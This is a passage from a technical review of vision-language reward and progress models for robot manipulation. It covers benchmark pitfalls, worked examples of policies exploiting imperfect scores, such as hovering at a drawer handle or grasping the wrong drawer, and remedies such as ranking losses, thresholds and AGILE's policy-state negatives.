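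The method adds general-purpose vision-language models to an existing progress model, whose weights stay frozen, instead of training a reward model on new negatives. One vision-language model identifies the robot's current step in the task, the progress model scores that step, and another vision-language model checks whether the step is finished. This check probably helps on videos that stop early, since the estimate no longer has to rise just because the video is about to end.

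Knowing the current step also matters because a single frame can't always show how far a task has progressed. *ProgressCompass* includes an episode where a robot must press the same button eight times, and a progress model gives nearly the same value after each press. Rewinding can't fix this because the frames look alike in either direction.

The researchers tested five existing models, including Robometer, on 120 episodes that require some memory of what came before. The models' average errors were between 16 and 31 points. When the researchers supplied the current step by hand, the errors fell to between 3 and 7 points. Some of this improvement was automatic, because they also placed each estimate at the true starting point of its step. When a model had to continue from its own previous estimate, its error fell by 7% to 70%, depending on the model.

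To reject a mismatch, a model has to give a video a lower score with the wrong instruction than with the right one, and VLAC gave the higher score with the wrong one. Its correct zeros for unrelated instructions don't show that it rejects mismatches, because a model that always outputs zero would get the same result, and that model would be off by about 50 points on an ordinary successful video.

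### Why a good confusion matrix doesn't imply a good ranking

We can compare the usual tests for these models by imagining three simple scorers on the example desk. The first counts frames. The second is the attempt detector from earlier, which ignores the outcome. The third ignores the instruction and outputs 1 if the robot has finished any task.

| Scorer | Correlation with time | Confusion matrix | Ranking of attempts |
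|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | Perfect | No diagonal | Attempts of equal length tie |
| Attempt detector | Partial | Clear diagonal | A slipped grasp ties with an open drawer |
| Finish detector that ignores instructions | Partial | No diagonal | Correct, if no attempt finishes another task |

The standard confusion matrix contains only successful videos, so it has the same matched pairs and shuffled negatives as an InfoNCE batch. A model that has learned to tell matched pairs from shuffled ones will do well on the matrix even if it can't recognize a completed task. Rollout ranking tests what shuffling leaves out by comparing better and worse attempts at the same instruction.

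Adding failed videos to the matrix may not help, because researchers often rescale the scores. Suppose a video of a drawer being fully opened scores 0.9 with "open the drawer" and 0.3 with "close the drawer", while a video of a slipped grasp scores 0.3 and 0.1. If each video's scores are rescaled to add up to 1, both videos get 0.75 and 0.25, so the scores no longer distinguish success from failure.

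It also makes results from different papers hard to compare. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models Liang and colleagues compared. Chen and colleagues used different videos and a different rescaling method, and in their test Robometer's diagonal was much fainter than TOPReward's. Huang and colleagues use a different measure, on which RynnValue scored 0.79 and the best of the older models scored 0.67.

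Rollout ranking has the opposite weakness. If the robot goes for the right object in every attempt, a model can rank the attempts correctly even if it would also reward work on the wrong object. RoboReward may be an example. Its smaller version scored 0.50 for ranking on Robometer's test videos, the best of any model from another team, so Liang and colleagues chose it as the comparison for a trial on a real robot arm.

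A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. A pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. Liang and colleagues trained it further for about 40 minutes, using either Robometer or RoboReward to supply the reward and detect when the task was done. Success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. In a harder two-stage task (putting corn in a pot, then putting on the lid), success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

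RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The rewritten instructions in RoboReward's training data may rarely have covered this case, whereas Robometer had trained on many videos paired with another task's instruction and a target of zero.

With 20 test attempts per policy, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap in the bowl task and about 0.004 for the gap in the two-stage task. Neither p-value accounts for differences between training runs. Besides using different negatives, Robometer gives a finer-grained reward than RoboReward and trained on far more data. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, its ranking score was 0.55, much closer to RoboReward's 0.50, but they didn't repeat the robot trial with that version.

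## What happens when a policy is trained on the score

A reward model can rank recorded attempts well and still make a poor reward, because training a policy on its score changes which attempts it has to score. Suppose the model overrates just one kind of failure, which makes up 1% of the test recordings. The error barely affects the test results, but a policy trained on the score will drift towards that failure, which may come to make up most of the robot's attempts. Unfinished attempts are an obvious candidate for this error, since shuffling instructions never produces an example in which an unfinished attempt is paired with its own instruction and labelled 0.

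### Hovering at the handle

With clips cut from successful episodes, the best possible score for "open the drawer" was 1.28 for a hand on the handle and 1.34 for an open drawer. Suppose the gripper starts at the handle, an attempt lasts at most 50 steps, and the policy receives the score at every step without discounting. Hovering there for all 50 steps earns

$$50\times1.28=64.$$

If the robot opens the drawer at step 20 and this ends the attempt, it earns

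$$19\times1.28+1.34\approx25.7.$$

The robot gets two and a half times as much reward for leaving the drawer shut as for opening it. An open drawer would need a score of nearly 40 to make the rewards equal, so a slightly more accurate reward model wouldn't help.

Discounting doesn't help either, because opening the drawer at once beats hovering forever only if $1.34>1.28/(1-\gamma)$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 0.045. Bahdanau and colleagues, for example, used 0.99.

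If the attempt continues after the drawer opens, the robot collects 1.34 for each remaining step and ends with 65.9, only 3% more than hovering earns. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty at every step. With a penalty of 1.34, hovering earns −3.0 and opening the drawer at step 20 earns −1.1. The penalty has to be at least about 1.28 for opening the drawer to earn more than hovering, so whoever sets it has to know roughly what an unfinished attempt scores. According to *CriticHack*, Robometer's published training recipe combines a per-step penalty with its progress score.

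### Paying only the change

The policy can instead receive only the change in the score at each step as its reward, as with LIV, so it gains nothing by waiting. For an arm that starts with a score of zero, the rewards add up to 1.28 if it stops at the handle and 1.34 if it opens the drawer.

Noise can easily hide a difference of 0.06 (0.05 before rounding the scores). If each final score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attempt that stops at the handle will outscore a finished one about a third of the time. The policy would need around 22 attempts of each kind for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Collecting more attempts helps only with random errors. If the model consistently overrates a hand on the handle by 0.1, perhaps because of the camera angle, the policy will learn to stop there.

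Some errors are far larger than 0.06. Lee and colleagues describe two by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot pulled a drawer open. The wording of the instruction can also affect the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies this problem by paraphrasing instructions for the same trajectory.

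A separate reward for real success helps much more when the policy is rewarded for changes in the score than when it receives the score at every step. With rewards for changes, a success bonus of 1 raises the total for opening the drawer to 2.34, well above the 1.28 for hovering. With the score given at every step, the same bonus brings the total for opening the drawer to only 26.7, compared with 64 for hovering. But a person or a program has to detect success, and in ReWiND's experiments a human judge does this.

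### Gripping nothing

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed behavior much like the hovering in this example. They trained simulated robot arms on the cosine similarity between the current image and the instruction. When told to close a window, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. When told to open a door, it moved to where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle.

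They then compared several rewards on ten tasks. They computed the similarity with LIV and gave it a weight of 0.05 when they combined it with a reward of 1 for real success.

| Reward and method | All ten tasks | Open the drawer | Reach a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success only | 37% | 20% | 60% |
| Similarity only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real success plus similarity | 28% | 0% | 80% |
| The same, with a helper policy | 54% | 40% | 100% |
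| FuRL | 76% | 80% | 100% |

Adding the similarity helped with reaching, where the gripper's position determines success, but not with opening the drawer. LOReL showed a similar split when Nair and colleagues removed its swapped images. The overall drop from 37% to 28% is weak evidence of harm because it corresponds to only four or five of 50 training runs. With CLIP's similarity instead of LIV's, the average was 38%, about the same as with no similarity.

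FuRL has two corrections. A helper policy, trained only on real success, takes turns controlling the robot until the robot has collected enough successes. This gets the robot away from places where the similarity is high but nothing happens. FuRL also adds two small networks to the frozen image and text encoders, and trains them with a ranking loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;S(o^-,l)-S(o^+,l)+\delta\big).$$

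Here $o^+$ is an image from a successful attempt, $o^-$ is one from a failed attempt, and $\delta$ is the required margin. A second term ranks later images from a success above earlier ones. Until an attempt succeeds, Fu and colleagues rank failed attempts by their similarity to an image of the goal.

The ranking accounts for the rise from 54% to 76%. It compares successes and failures under the same instruction, which shuffling can't do, but it needs the true success signal to tell them apart. It also mislabels some comparisons, because the first image of a successful attempt must rank above the last image of a failed one, even if the failed attempt got further.

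### Rewards for falling off cliffs

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues tested whether a similarity reward helps with long tasks. They gave agents a list of instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft) and Minigrid (a grid world with long sequences of places to visit). The agents received each game's own sparse reward plus a reward from CLIP-style models trained further on expert play.

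The table shows results for the reward model that evaluates only the current image. The novelty bonus rewards an agent for seeing new things and uses no instructions. Higher scores are better, but scores from different games aren't comparable.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
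| One payment above a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, reduced when frequent | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The similarity reward halved the agent's score in Minigrid and nearly halved it in Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key, but it collected rewards across much of the room, including for falling off cliffs. The reward models also failed on recorded play. They still gave high scores when Huang and colleagues joined two instructions but kept only the first half of the behavior.

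They argue that such false positives do more damage than missed successes. To test this, they started with a perfect reward function and either removed a share of the correct rewards or added rewards of 0.1 at the same share of map locations. The added rewards did more damage. But a map has far more locations than goals, so they added far more rewards than they removed, and the experiment doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one missed success. They also show mathematically that overestimates can raise an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one, but the actual shortfall may be well below that bound.

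Their correction, BiMI, pays once when the similarity passes a high threshold, which they set using known matches. It also subtracts the share of recent steps at which the model considered the instruction fulfilled:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big),$$

where $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p(l)$ is that share. If the model considered an instruction fulfilled at 30% of recent steps, the payment falls from 1 to 0.7. This worked well in Minigrid, and the combination with the novelty bonus was the best in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, every version did worse than no added reward.

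A threshold also can't separate scores that are nearly equal. On the example desk, with the same random error of 0.1, a threshold that accepts 90% of open drawers would be about 1.21. The score for a hand on the handle would exceed it three times out of four. Giving the reward only once limits what the robot can gain by hovering, but the robot can still get it without opening the drawer.

### Making the judge stricter

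Large vision-language models make the same kind of error when asked whether a task is finished. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a nut onto a peg, with such a model as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Rewriting the model's prompt reduced the errors. A second model proposes new instructions, and a program tests each one on clips taken from the start of a few successful demonstrations. The correct answer is "not finished" for any clip that ends before the task is done. The search gives 100 times as much weight to rejecting unfinished clips as to accepting finished ones. On a can-moving task, the share of unfinished clips judged successful fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of finished clips judged successful also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

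These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they probably overstate how reliable the new prompt is. Policies still learned better with the rewritten prompts. On a physical robot putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original prompt. *VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler method, counting an attempt as successful only if the model assigns a probability above 0.8 to "yes". This threshold greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labeled attempts.

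### When successes and failures rise together

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model even as its success rate improves. *CriticHack* trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several, using either Robometer's score or the simulator's completion signal as the reward.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
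| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The usual test on recorded attempts would have given little warning. Before the policy was trained, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to reject. But its scores barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer and to 10% after training with the completion signal.

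*CriticHack* explains this with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting behavior. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each attempt its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

The same rule applies to unfinished attempts. Suppose the reward is the final score, and a policy on the example desk opens the drawer 10% of the time, stops with a hand on the handle 30% of the time, and otherwise does nothing useful.

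| Outcome | Score | Before training | With $\beta=1$ | With $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 1.34 | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Hand on handle | 1.28 | 30% | 52% | 69% |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 60% | 29% | 0.2% |

The success rate triples, but more than two thirds of attempts end with the drawer shut. At the start, the first two outcomes both score well above the average of 0.52, so both become more common. An unfinished attempt becomes more common if it scores above the policy's average, even when a finished attempt scores higher.

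This means that someone can test a reward model before training a policy on it by recording the initial policy's attempts, labeling their outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. In all nine of the paper's main studies, a version of this test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. The formula assumes that training only reweights existing behavior, so the test can miss failures that the initial policy never produces.

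### Using the policy's attempts as negatives

An older approach trains the reward model on the policy's own behavior. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced AGILE in 2018 and tested it in a grid world where an agent moves colored blocks. The positives are images of finished tasks paired with their instructions. For negatives, AGILE draws images from a store of the policy's recent states and pairs each with the instruction the policy was trying to follow. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as for shuffled pairs.

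The reward model and the policy train at the same time. If the robot on the example desk learned to hover at the handle, images of it hovering would enter the store with "open the drawer" and the label 0. The reward model would learn to score them lower, and the policy would have to try something else. If the robot moved the stapler instead, images of that would also become negatives.

Problems begin when the policy starts to succeed, because its successes also get the label 0. The reward model's best output for a state is $p_+/(p_++p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are how often the state occurs among the positives and the negatives. Suppose the positives show an open drawer from ten equally common angles, but the policy's successes always show it from the same one of these angles, and that view makes up 30% of the negatives. The best output for that view is $0.1/(0.1+0.3)=0.25$. AGILE gives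 a reward of 1 only when the output is above one half, so the robot would no longer get any reward for opening the drawer.

Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the policy's states by the model's current output and discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Discarding 75% and training on the rest worked best. When they discarded fewer, learning started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. They acknowledge that discarding too many states can remove the most informative negatives. For example, if the model wrongly scores a hand on the handle as a success, the filter tends to discard that state.

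With this setting, agents followed instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square 99.5% of the time. Agents trained on the true reward, and also trained to predict it, reached 99.9%. Early in training, the reward model's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on the filter. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors helped the policy get started. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose agents couldn't correct a false positive by exploiting it.

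| | Shuffled negatives | The policy's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Existing episodes | Practice by the current policy |
| Available | Before any practice | Only during practice |
| Errors covered | Mostly confusing one task with another | Whatever the policy is doing wrong, unless the filter removes it |
| False negatives | Instructions that happen to be true | Successes, which become more common as the policy improves |

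Neither kind of negative example needs a person to label failures, but the policy's own states take far longer to collect. AGILE trained for 500 million steps, which would take one robot about 19 months at ten steps per second. Newer training methods need far fewer steps, and a policy has to practice anyway, so much of this time isn't extra. But the reward model has to keep training during that practice, and it learns little about mistakes the policy hasn't yet made. AGILE also needed more than 100,000 examples of finished tasks for its best results, and reached only about 60% success with 8,000.

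Bahdanau and colleagues didn't compare AGILE with a model trained on shuffled pairs, so they left the relative benefit untested. They froze a trained reward model and reused it after making the red squares immovable. Success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%, and training the policy further with the frozen model raised it to 69%. The reward model had therefore learned something about finished tasks that still helped when the policy had to find new ways to complete them.
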